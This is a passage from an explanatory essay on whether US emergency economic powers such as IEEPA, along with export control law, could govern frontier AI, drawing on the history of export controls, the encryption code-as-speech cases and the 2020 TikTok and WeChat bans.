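# Emergency economic powers as a means of governing frontier AI

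## How American emergency economic powers work

A US president who declares a national emergency can take control of much of the country's economic dealings with foreigners the same day. The main source of that power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets a president freeze property, forbid payments, ban a foreign service and bar Americans from doing business with a named person, all without a vote in Congress. Presidents first used the law against hostile governments. They later applied it to drug traffickers, terrorists and hackers, and in recent years to apps, cloud computing and investment in artificial intelligence.

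Congress wrote IEEPA for temporary crises, but AI development has no end in view, and any rules for it would have to hold for years. Whether an emergency power can govern AI for that long depends partly on the text of a few statutes and partly on what presidents, judges and companies have done with them.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers send requests to the model over the internet and receive answers. A government can stop API access by ordering the developer to close accounts. Nobody can recall published weights, so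 an order to the developer does not stop people who already have copies from using them.

### Where IEEPA came from

IEEPA replaced an older statute that had come to be used well beyond its original purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with wartime enemies, and in 1933 extended it to any national emergency a president declared in peacetime. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2025), describes how presidents then used the 1917 act for decades to block payments, restrict exports, discourage gold hoarding and limit foreign direct investment in American companies. When congressional committees investigated in the 1970s, they found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years.

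Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun later called the old law a "one-way ratchet", because presidents were slow to end the emergencies they declared. *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers* (Boyle, 2021) quotes him alongside the House committee report on IEEPA, which held that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". Congress passed two statutes to limit them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency, and IEEPA, passed a year later, lists the economic powers that come with one. But lawmakers rejected a firm limit on how long an IEEPA emergency could last, because they wanted the president to be able to respond to unforeseeable events. This left presidents largely free to decide how long an emergency lasts.

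### From finding to freeze

To use these powers, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, economy or foreign relations, and the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. Neither statute defines those words. The president has to report the reasons to Congress, but nobody has to approve them, and judges have been reluctant to question them. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a long history of judicial deference and gives *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) as an example. In that case the Supreme Court allowed the president to use IEEPA to cancel the claims that American litigants had secured on Iranian property.

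The president then signs an executive order that declares the emergency, invokes IEEPA and describes the threat. The order goes to Congress and is published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. IEEPA requires a separate emergency for each new threat, so a president cannot apply an emergency declared over Iranian hostages to Chinese software. In practice, presidents can still expand an old emergency well beyond its original scope. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a record of every declaration and its later history, lists five orders amending the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, including President Joe Biden's 2023 order on the safe development of AI.

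Once the order is in force, the president can regulate international payments, block property and regulate transactions in which a foreign national has an interest, and require companies to keep records and hand them over. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, listed these as the main powers at a briefing for congressional staff, which Brookings' *IEEPA and Its Limits* summarizes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that these powers do not include imposing tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The president also cannot ordinarily keep property that the government freezes. Congress added a power to confiscate foreign property in 2001, but only for times when the United States is fighting or has been attacked, and Casey and colleagues found only one use of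 it, against the Iraqi government's assets in March 2003.

The executive order often only describes a category of target, such as foreigners who interfere in an American election, and leaves the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) to decide whom to name. When OFAC names a person or company, a step called designation, American banks and businesses must immediately look for any property of the target, freeze it, and report to OFAC within ten days. As Boyle explains, the duty falls on others, not the target. It binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the country, and American companies, including their foreign branches. OFAC can fine a company even if it did not know it was dealing with a target.

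Designation can be ruinous, and the target has few procedural protections. OFAC's rules do not require it to show the target the evidence or hold a hearing, and it has no deadline for deciding an appeal. If the target sues, the court reviews only the record the government compiled, which may include hearsay and classified material that the target never sees. The lack of procedural requirements is a large part of why IEEPA appeals to an administration that wants to act quickly. A regulator seeking the same result under ordinary law would usually have to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them.

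### The foreign interest

IEEPA gives the president power only over property and transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A Senate committee said in 1977 that the bill would grant no authority to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions", and that limit matters more for AI than any other part of the text. The law plainly covers a contract between an American developer and a customer in Shanghai, but it does not cover even a dangerous model if an American company trains it at home with American money and sells it only to Americans.

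OFAC reads "interest" to mean any interest, direct or indirect, and "property" to include contracts of every kind and intangible things, whether the right exists now or may arise later. The government could find such an interest in many places at a frontier developer with foreign shareholders, foreign customers and a foreign chip supplier. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury designated several Islamic charities based in the United States on the ground that foreigners had an interest in them. The charities sued, and according to the Brookings summary, courts held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures applied to Americans and residents, which called for some judicial process before a freeze and review after it. The government has designated few Americans since. A broad reading of foreign interest can thus bring an American company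 within the statute, but the company keeps its constitutional rights, and the source of the threat must still lie substantially abroad.

### What the president may not touch

Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate personal communications, humanitarian donations, travel, or the exchange of information, though the president can waive the exception for donations. Only the exception for information is relevant to software and AI.

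Congress enacted the Berman Amendment, named after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman of California, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It denies the president authority to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, posters, photographs, tapes, compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. Congress wanted to stop sanctions from becoming a form of censorship. An embargo on Cuban goods such as cigars should not extend to books, because the First Amendment protects Americans' freedom to read them.

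The protection does not cover material that the government already controls for reasons of national security, or for foreign policy reasons connected with weapons proliferation or terrorism. A file can therefore lose its protection if an agency later puts it under export control for one of these reasons.

The statute's text does not clearly settle whether an AI model's weights are informational material. Weights are a file of numbers that people post, download and study, much as they would a data set or a manual. But people also use weights to run a model, which doesn't require reading them. The statute's list of examples, last revised in 1994, points toward works that people read, watch or listen to. API access looks more like a service than like anything on the list, although it usually returns text to the customer. An administration that wanted to ban a foreign model under IEEPA should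 expect a court challenge on this point, and it could not be sure of winning.

### How an emergency ends

An emergency lapses after one year unless the president renews it, which requires little justification. On November 3, 2026, the president extended the oldest emergency still in force, which Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the extension in one sentence, on the grounds that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Even missing the deadline may have no consequences. According to the Brennan Center, a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president renewed it late, yet presidents have continued to renew and expand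 it.

Under the 1976 act, Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needed a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" violate the Constitution, because a measure with the force of law has to go to the president for signature or veto. Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto like any bill. A president who wants to keep an emergency will veto a resolution to end it, so opponents need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center agreed, in an interview published by Connecticut Public (2025), that the Court had removed the check on the president's power but left the power in place.

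As of September 2025, according to Casey and colleagues, no emergency under the 1976 act had ended without the president's assent. Members of Congress introduced only one joint resolution to end an emergency between 1976 and 2019. From 2019 to September 2025 they introduced 23, of which 11 concerned IEEPA. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, through a one-sentence law reprinted in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, but Biden signed it, and that emergency did not rest on IEEPA.

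The same study counts 77 emergencies that invoked IEEPA up to that date, of which 46 were still in force and 31 had ended. Their average length was more than nine years. The Brennan Center list, which also includes emergencies declared under other laws, had reached 91 by June 24, 2026. For all emergencies in force at once, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counted 50, and the post on Notice & Comment counted 54, up from 30 in 2013. The two counts may differ partly because they were made on different dates. Either figure is more than ten times the four emergencies that alarmed the Senate in the 1970s. Presidents of both parties have declared emergencies. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* gave totals in 2025 of 21 for Trump over two terms, 14 for George W. Bush, 12 for Barack Obama and 11 for Biden.

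The average emergency lasts nine years, and Congress has often gone along with presidents' use of the power. In several statutes it has told them to use IEEPA for sanctions it wanted. But the average includes both emergencies that the two parties support and ones they dispute. Emergencies over Iran, terrorism or North Korea last because every president, of either party, has wanted to keep them. Where the parties disagree, an emergency can end when the presidency changes hands. Trump declared one against the International Criminal Court in June 2020, Biden ended it in April 2021, and Trump declared a new one in February 2025. Biden's emergency over violence in the West Bank lasted from February 2024 until the day Trump returned to office. AI policy could fall into either group, so the nine-year average is not a reliable guide to how long an AI emergency would last.

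### The power grid, on and off and on

On May 1, 2020, Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the network of large generators and high-voltage lines that supplies local utilities. He was concerned that an adversary could sabotage the grid through components it had supplied. The Energy Department issued a prohibition order based on the declaration. On January 20, 2021, his first day in office, Biden suspended Trump's executive order for 90 days. The Brennan Center list shows no later renewal or formal termination, so under the one-year rule the emergency would have expired on May 1, 2021, without an announcement.

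More than five years later, on August 26, 2026, Trump declared the emergency again in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order finds that the threat has grown more acute, in part because data centers and AI have made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. It covers transformers, inverters, batteries, control systems and related software. It follows the IEEPA template closely. The ban applies only to transactions in which a foreign country or national has some interest in the property, and the order specifies that an interest in the supply contract is enough.

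According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises companies on sanctions, the order's core prohibitions apply to a transaction only after the energy secretary has determined that the equipment comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The department has 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules. It may also draw up a list of approved vendors.

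After the same determinations, the secretary can require a utility to isolate, disconnect or replace foreign equipment that it installed before the order. A utility that bought a Chinese transformer in 2023, when no bulk-power emergency existed, may now have to remove it. Because transformers last for decades, a company buying one cannot rely on the current rule, whether strict or lax, and has to guess at the views of future presidents.

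### The Defense Production Act and export control law

IEEPA is often mentioned alongside two other statutes that work differently. The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, finance new production, and demand information from industry. It requires no foreign interest, so it can apply to an American AI company's dealings inside the United States. Its main powers do not depend on a declaration under the National Emergencies Act, although an emergency can loosen some of the conditions on financing. The Brennan Center list links five DPA determinations of April 2026 to the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Its weakness as a tool for AI safety is that it mostly compels companies to produce and report, which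 makes it an awkward basis for ordering them to stop.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is permanent and does not depend on a declared emergency. It authorizes controls on civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Before 2018, such controls relied for long periods on IEEPA. ECRA requires no annual renewal, and a license requirement stays in place until BIS changes it.

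Although ECRA is a permanent statute, it can work as quickly as an emergency order. BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, BIS can also treat that as an export to the employee's home country. This "deemed export" rule matters a good deal to AI laboratories because they employ many foreign researchers. ECRA also exempts most BIS actions from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court.

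None of the three laws was written to decide whether an American company may release a powerful model to the American public. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only when there is a foreign interest and a foreign threat. The Export Control Reform Act applies only when technology is exported or a foreign person receives it. The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign element, but its main purpose is production. To control a domestic release, an administration has to find a foreign element in it, which is often possible, or use a law beyond its intended purpose.

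### Why the United States, and a Dutch comparison

American law takes up most of this history because many leading AI developers are American and American sanctions can affect companies abroad. Banks around the world clear dollar payments through the United States, so an order from Washington can stop a deal between two foreign companies. Boyle cites a Taiwanese company that transferred oil to an Iranian one. OFAC claimed jurisdiction over the Taiwanese company because it had once filed for bankruptcy in an American court. No other government has an emergency power with that reach, or has used one as often.

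Other countries do have such laws. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential supplies, against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The order left Wingtech's ownership in place but allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions that might move production or knowledge out of Europe. Within days China stopped chip exports from Nexperia's plant there, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would run short. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after talks with Beijing. Neither the courts nor parliament had overturned it in its seven weeks, but China's retaliation had made it too damaging to keep.

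### Four tests

Four tests make it easier to compare measures as different as a chip order, an app ban and a sanction on a piece of software.

A measure's reach is whom and what it covered in practice. An order worded to cover everything may still miss domestic dealings, protected information, or copies of a file already in circulation.

Whether an emergency action survives in court depends a good deal on the kind of challenge. Judges have seldom questioned a president's claim that a threat exists, and Boyle reports that they owe the government "extreme deference" in designation cases. They have been more willing to ask whether the statute or the Constitution permits the president's specific action, as they did in the cases brought by the charities and by the importers who fought the tariffs.

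Ease of reversal means who can end the measure and how quickly. A president can revoke an executive order within a day, or let it lapse by failing to renew the emergency behind it, while repealing a statute takes a new act of Congress.

The effect on companies is the hardest of the four to measure, because much of it never reaches a court or an official record. Banks refuse even transactions that the sanctions rules exempt, such as payments for humanitarian goods, because they fear penalties and damage to their reputations. As a result, a measure can restrict lawful business that its text doesn't prohibit.

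## Export controls that ran on declared emergencies, 1994 to 2018

The best evidence that emergency powers can govern a technology for decades comes from American export controls, which Congress meant to run under ordinary law. From August 1994 to August 2018, controls on civilian goods, software and technology with military uses rested almost entirely on declared emergencies. Presidents declared these emergencies because Congress had let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire, not because of a crisis. They used IEEPA to keep the Act's regulations, the EAR, in force.

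### Stopgaps that lasted 24 years

Congress gave the Act an expiry date and repeatedly failed to renew it in time. President Gerald Ford kept export controls in force during a nine-month lapse in the 1970s with an order under the Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1983, Ronald Reagan became the first president to declare an emergency under IEEPA for this purpose, and Casey and colleagues list six such emergencies in all.

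| Executive order | President | Emergency began | Emergency ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12444 | Ronald Reagan | October 14, 1983 | December 20, 1983 |
| 12470 | Ronald Reagan | March 30, 1984 | July 12, 1985 |
| 12730 | George H. W. Bush | September 30, 1990 | September 30, 1993 |
| 12923 | Bill Clinton | June 30, 1994 | August 19, 1994 |
| 12924 | Bill Clinton | August 19, 1994 | April 4, 2001 |
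| 13222 | George W. Bush | August 17, 2001 | Still in force in January 2024 |

Clinton's first order filled a gap of a few days before Congress extended the Act on July 5, 1994. The extension ran only to August 20, and Clinton declared a new emergency the day before. According to the Export Administration Regulations' *Legal Authority* (2001), a compilation of the statutes and orders behind the rules, Congress did not revive the Act until November 13, 2000, and it lapsed again on August 20, 2001. Bush had revoked Clinton's order in April 2001, in the White House's *Termination of Emergency Authority for Certain Export Controls* (2001), and had to declare a new emergency four months later. The Act was in force for about nine months of the 24 years.

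Both presidents described the arrangement as temporary. In *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, Clinton (1994) promised to end the June order once a bill renewing the Act became law. In *Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, Bush (2001) looked forward to signing such a bill "in the near future", but that took another 17 years.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the lapse of an American statute fits that description poorly. Clinton (1994), in *Executive Order 12924*, found the threat in foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology and in foreign boycotts, "in light of the expiration" of the Export Administration Act. Foreigners had wanted American technology all along, so the only new element was Congress's inaction. The International Trade Compliance Update (2017) reported that when the president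 renewed the emergency in August 2017, the stated reason was still that Congress had not renewed the Act.

Members of Congress tried to pass a new export control law. The Senate Banking Committee unanimously approved a bill in September 1999, but senators then placed holds on it (Congressional Research Service, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, 2002). Senator Mike Enzi introduced another bill in January 2001, and Representative Benjamin Gilman introduced a House companion in July (Congressional Research Service, 2002). A House committee attached 35 amendments to Gilman's bill (Fergusson, Shuey and Elwell, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, 2003). In November 2001 the House passed only an extension of the old Act, and the Senate did not take it up that year.

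Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization law, which it rarely fails to enact. The new Act repealed most of the old one and became the authority for the existing regulations, so exporters kept the same rules. But Congress left in place three sections of the old Act, which Casey and colleagues describe as aimed at weapons proliferation, and told the president to carry them out through IEEPA. The emergency Bush declared because the old Act had expired has therefore continued even after most of that Act was repealed.

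### Why nobody ended it

Clinton, Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump all renewed these emergencies. Legislators disagreed over how strict a new statute should be, but hardly anyone in power wanted to end controls entirely. If an emergency had expired without a replacement, the government would have lost its legal basis for licensing everything on the control list, from machine tools to chemicals, and no president had a reason to let that happen. Clinton pointed out in a 1994 message (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents) that neither branch had let export controls lapse since Congress first enacted them.

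The orders also required little new work from the government. They continued the rules, licenses and other decisions that the Commerce Department had already issued, so the same officials went on processing the same kinds of applications. This continuity helped exporters, because a company with a license could ship without wondering whether the license was still valid. Companies that depended on licenses also had reason to keep quiet. A 1996 National Research Council report, which a federal appeals court later quoted in a case about encryption, found that software vendors felt "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so avoided complaining publicly.

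Congress helped mainly by doing nothing, and judges gave that inaction legal weight. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld convictions for exporting laser mirrors without a license during the gap that Ford had covered. The defendants, the Spawrs, argued that there had been no real emergency. The court declined to second-guess the president on that point and said Congress had approved of the practice as well as tolerated it. By the 1990s some members of Congress were openly criticizing the practice, but their criticism did not change the law.

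### What an emergency order could not carry over

A president can continue an expired law's rules only as far as IEEPA would authorize them. Clinton's order of August 1994 therefore kept the old rules except where they conflicted with IEEPA's section on penalties or its list of protected subjects. Violators faced IEEPA's fines, which were well below the Act's until Congress raised them in 2007. Commerce's export investigators also lost the police powers the Act had given them, and worked as special deputies of the U.S. Marshals Service until Congress restored those powers in 2010.

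Defendants and companies tested the remaining gaps in court with mixed results, as cases collected by Casey and colleagues show. In *United States v. Mechanic* (1987), the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for attempting an illegal export, although the expired Act had not expressly made attempts a crime. But in *United States v. Quinn* (2005), a district judge held that the ban on conspiracies had lapsed with the Act. The judge reasoned that Congress could have meant IEEPA to preserve only what export law covered when IEEPA passed in 1977, which did not include conspiracy.

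In 2003 the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department keep withholding exporters' confidential information, because Congress had renewed the Act in 2000 knowing that the emergency orders protected that information. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the same court refused to hear a company's direct appeal. Commerce had told the company to file there, but only Congress can give a court jurisdiction, and IEEPA does not let the president do so.

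None of these rulings changed the basic requirement to get a license. But the government lost some tools for punishing violators and had to litigate questions that a renewed statute would have settled. An agency with decades of practice and a cooperative industry could tolerate these weaknesses, but they would be more serious for a new program, which would have neither.

### Encryption moves to the Commerce Department

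Encryption software is the closest early parallel to model weights. It was a file that anyone could copy, it was useful and possibly dangerous when run, and scholars wanted to publish it. Intelligence agencies opposed its spread because they relied on reading foreign communications.

Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption as a munition under a permanent statute, the Arms Export Control Act. On November 15, 1996, Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, where the controls rested on the emergency declared in 1994 rather than on permanent law. According to the order, the government controlled the software for its "functional capacity, rather than because of any informational value".

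Commerce published its rule on December 30. Encryption software needed a license for every destination except Canada, and it did not qualify for the exemptions that covered other software in the public domain or from basic research and teaching. Posting a program on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad, but a printed book containing the same program did not count as one. Some commercial products could avoid individual licensing after a one-time review. These included weaker products, with keys of up to 56 bits, if the maker promised to develop versions whose keys could be recovered.

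### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that was less than four printed pages long. He wrote it partly to protest export rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions, which are common routines that reduce any input to an output of fixed size. Snuffle showed how to build encryption from a hash function. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, and the department classified it as a munition.

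Bernstein sued, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. That December she held that the munitions rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Clinton had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier, so Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, which were issued under IEEPA.

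The government won nearly every argument about IEEPA in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to decide whether the president had exceeded his authority under the statute, though it was willing to review Commerce's actions. It read "property" in which a foreigner has an interest broadly enough to include software. It also rejected the argument that software is exempt as personal communication, partly because that exemption excludes transfers of anything of value and encryption exports were potentially worth billions of dollars.

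Bernstein's best statutory argument was the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from IEEPA unless the government already controls them for certain security reasons. Encryption was not on Commerce's list when Congress last revised the amendment in April 1994, and Bernstein argued that later additions did not count. Patel thought it would be odd for Congress to have frozen the list when the government has to respond to changing threats. Under Patel's reading, a president who wanted to restrict model weights would only need Commerce to list them first.

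The rules still failed under the First Amendment. Commerce had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court, and officials had no standard to apply beyond national security and foreign policy interests. Patel also criticized the exemption for books. It meant the rules would stop only foreigners who lacked the skill to turn a printed program into a working one, and they were presumably not the government's main concern.

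The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel on the First Amendment, two to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not allow officials to license speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it.

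The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. The record was also one-sided, because Bernstein had submitted many declarations about how scholars use source code and the government had offered nothing to rebut them.

### Karn, Junger and the change of rules

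Other challengers did worse at first. Philip Karn, an engineer, had received permission to export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. A district court in Washington, D.C., rejected his suit in 1996. It assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the code did, and it refused to review the decision to list the disk as a munition. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and the case never produced a decision on IEEPA.

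Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of five programs needed a license, and that a textbook chapter could be exported on paper without a license but might need one in electronic form. A district judge ruled for the government in 1998, calling encryption software "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware".

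The rules changed before Junger's appeal was decided. In September 1999, a majority of the active judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. In January 2000, before they could rehear it, Commerce issued new regulations that let programmers publish open-source encryption code online without waiting for a license if they notified the government. Many other encryption products remained under control. The court then sent Bernstein's case back to Patel, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the renewed suit produced no appellate ruling on them.

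Junger fared better in April 2000, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down any rule. It said that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but required the government to prove that the harm was real and that the regulation would directly reduce it. It then sent the case back for review of the new regulations.

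Of these decisions, only the Sixth Circuit's is a standing appellate precedent on code as speech, and it binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Lawyers often cite the Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion, which has the fuller reasoning, but it has had no force since the court withdrew it. Patel's rulings concerned regulations that no longer exist, and other judges are free to disagree with them, including the reading of the Berman Amendment, which neither appeals court reviewed. The Supreme Court took up none of the three cases.

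The government changed the encryption rules twice while courts were reviewing them, and each time the courts had to start over or stop. An agency that can amend its regulations can give up a legally vulnerable rule and keep the power behind it. Commerce's strict version of the rules lasted about three years, though the emergency behind the EAR lasted for decades.

### Whether AI fits the pattern

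Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than Snuffle did, because people write source code for other people to read and nobody can read weights that way. Weights are more like object code, whose status the Ninth Circuit panel left undecided. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can examine and modify them, and evidence of that practice might help the argument considerably. The programs and papers that explain how to train a model have a stronger claim, since they are much more like what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. A licensing rule for them would need at least deadlines, clear standards and access to a court.

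AI has only part of the political agreement that supported the earlier emergencies. Both parties have supported keeping advanced technology from China, but they have not agreed on whether the government should decide if an American company may release a model at home. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on the first day of his second term.

The Bureau of Industry and Security already has the licensing officers, investigators and rulebook to run export controls on AI. But officials could set a threshold for encryption controls at a key length of 56 bits, which anyone could check, and no comparable number measures how dangerous a model is. The computing used in training is easy to count, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount.

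Frontier AI developers would probably want emergency controls to end, whereas long-licensed exporters wanted continuity. The developers built their worldwide API businesses without needing a license for each customer, so the end of an emergency would mean fewer restrictions and more revenue for them. Encryption vendors were in much the same position in the 1990s, which may help explain why Commerce relaxed its encryption controls while the rest of the system continued.

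Judges accepted the old emergencies because Congress had written the controls, let them lapse and then raised no effective objection when presidents continued them. The largest difference is that an emergency over frontier AI would have no expired AI statute to continue, so a president could not claim to be preserving what Congress had once chosen. For exports, the president no longer needs that argument, because ECRA is permanent. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was already based on it.

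Export controls are harder to apply to releases inside the United States. The encryption rules covered domestic publication by treating a post on an open website as an export, and the same definition could cover a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download. It would not cover a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access only to Americans.

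## The TikTok and WeChat orders of 2020 and the TikTok law of 2024

The encryption rules restricted what Americans could send abroad. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to try to cut Americans off from TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps that millions of them already used. Federal judges blocked both bans before they took effect. In 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it. After returning to office, Trump declined to enforce it for a year.

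### What the orders would have banned

TikTok, a short-video app then owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, had more than 100 million American users in 2020. WeChat, which combines messaging, social media and payments and belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, had about 19 million regular users in the United States. Trump signed an order against each on August 6, 2020, basing both on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. The main reasons given in the orders were that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain Americans' personal data from the apps and might use the apps to censor posts and spread disinformation.

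Each order banned "transactions" with the app's Chinese owner and gave the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, 45 days to specify which transactions were covered. Ross published his lists on September 18. App stores would have to stop offering TikTok and its updates within days. From November 12, American companies would no longer be allowed to host the app, carry its traffic under contract, speed up delivery of its videos or use its code in their own software. The WeChat list contained similar bans, added one on payments, and was to take effect almost at once.

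The lists applied to dealings between businesses, and the government assured the court in the WeChat case that it would not penalize people for using the app to communicate. But Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes". A foreign chatbot depends on many of the same suppliers, so a similar order could make it unavailable to Americans without banning its use.

On August 14 Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by November 12. That order rested on the law governing foreign investment reviews, not on IEEPA, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, handled it. Two weeks later China added content-recommendation technology to its export controls, which gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

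### WeChat's users and the First Amendment

A group of users, not Tencent, brought the WeChat case. On September 19, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban nationwide in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that the users had raised "serious questions" under the First Amendment and stood to suffer much more from a ban than the government would from a delay. Under the test used in western states, that was enough to block the ban without finding that the users would probably win.

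The users presented evidence that WeChat was often the only way to reach relatives in China, which blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, and that many users spoke too little English to switch to an American app. Elaine Peng, one of the plaintiffs, ran a mental health charity that served more than 400 people through WeChat, most of them elderly or with limited English. Beeler thought the ban might fail even the more lenient test for rules that do not single out particular messages. The government had considerable evidence about China in general but only modest evidence about WeChat, and it had obvious alternatives, such as keeping the app off government devices.

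The users also argued that IEEPA bars the president from regulating personal communications. At that early stage, Beeler was not persuaded that withdrawing technical support from an app amounted to prohibiting the messages people sent on it.

The government asked the Ninth Circuit to let the WeChat ban take effect during its appeal. A three-judge panel unanimously refused on October 26, according to the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's press release *Ninth Circuit Denies Government’s Latest Attempt to Ban WeChat* (2020). JURIST's *Federal appeals court rejects DOJ request for immediate ban on WeChat* (2020) reports that the panel refused because the government had not shown it would suffer imminent and irreparable injury while it waited.

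### TikTok's first injunction

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington, D.C. On September 27, hours before the app stores had to remove TikTok, Judge Carl Nichols blocked that part of the ban in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He found that the ban probably violated two statutory limits, the Berman Amendment and the bar on regulating personal communications, so he did not need to decide the constitutional claims.

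The government argued that it had only stopped some companies from doing business with TikTok. Nichols replied that the Berman Amendment forbids both direct and indirect regulation of informational materials, "whether commercial or otherwise". TikTok's videos closely resembled the films, photographs and news feeds listed in the statute. The government also argued that users' posts fell outside the exception for personal communications because they were valuable to TikTok. But a letter also has some value to the company that carries it, so the government's reading would leave the exception protecting almost nothing.

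The government's best argument was that if the exceptions covered TikTok, a hostile government could come to dominate the country's data services and IEEPA would leave the president unable to respond. Nichols admitted that there was "something to this argument" but could find no support for it in the text. Congress had expressly protected news wires, even though an adversary could also use them to spread misinformation.

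### Two readings of "indirectly"

The second ruling against the TikTok ban came in a suit by three of the app's users, Douglas Marland, Cosette Rinab and Alec Chambers. Each had between 1.8 and 2.7 million followers, and Rinab earned $5,000 to $10,000 for each video she made for a brand. On October 30, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all of Commerce's prohibitions, relying only on the Berman Amendment.

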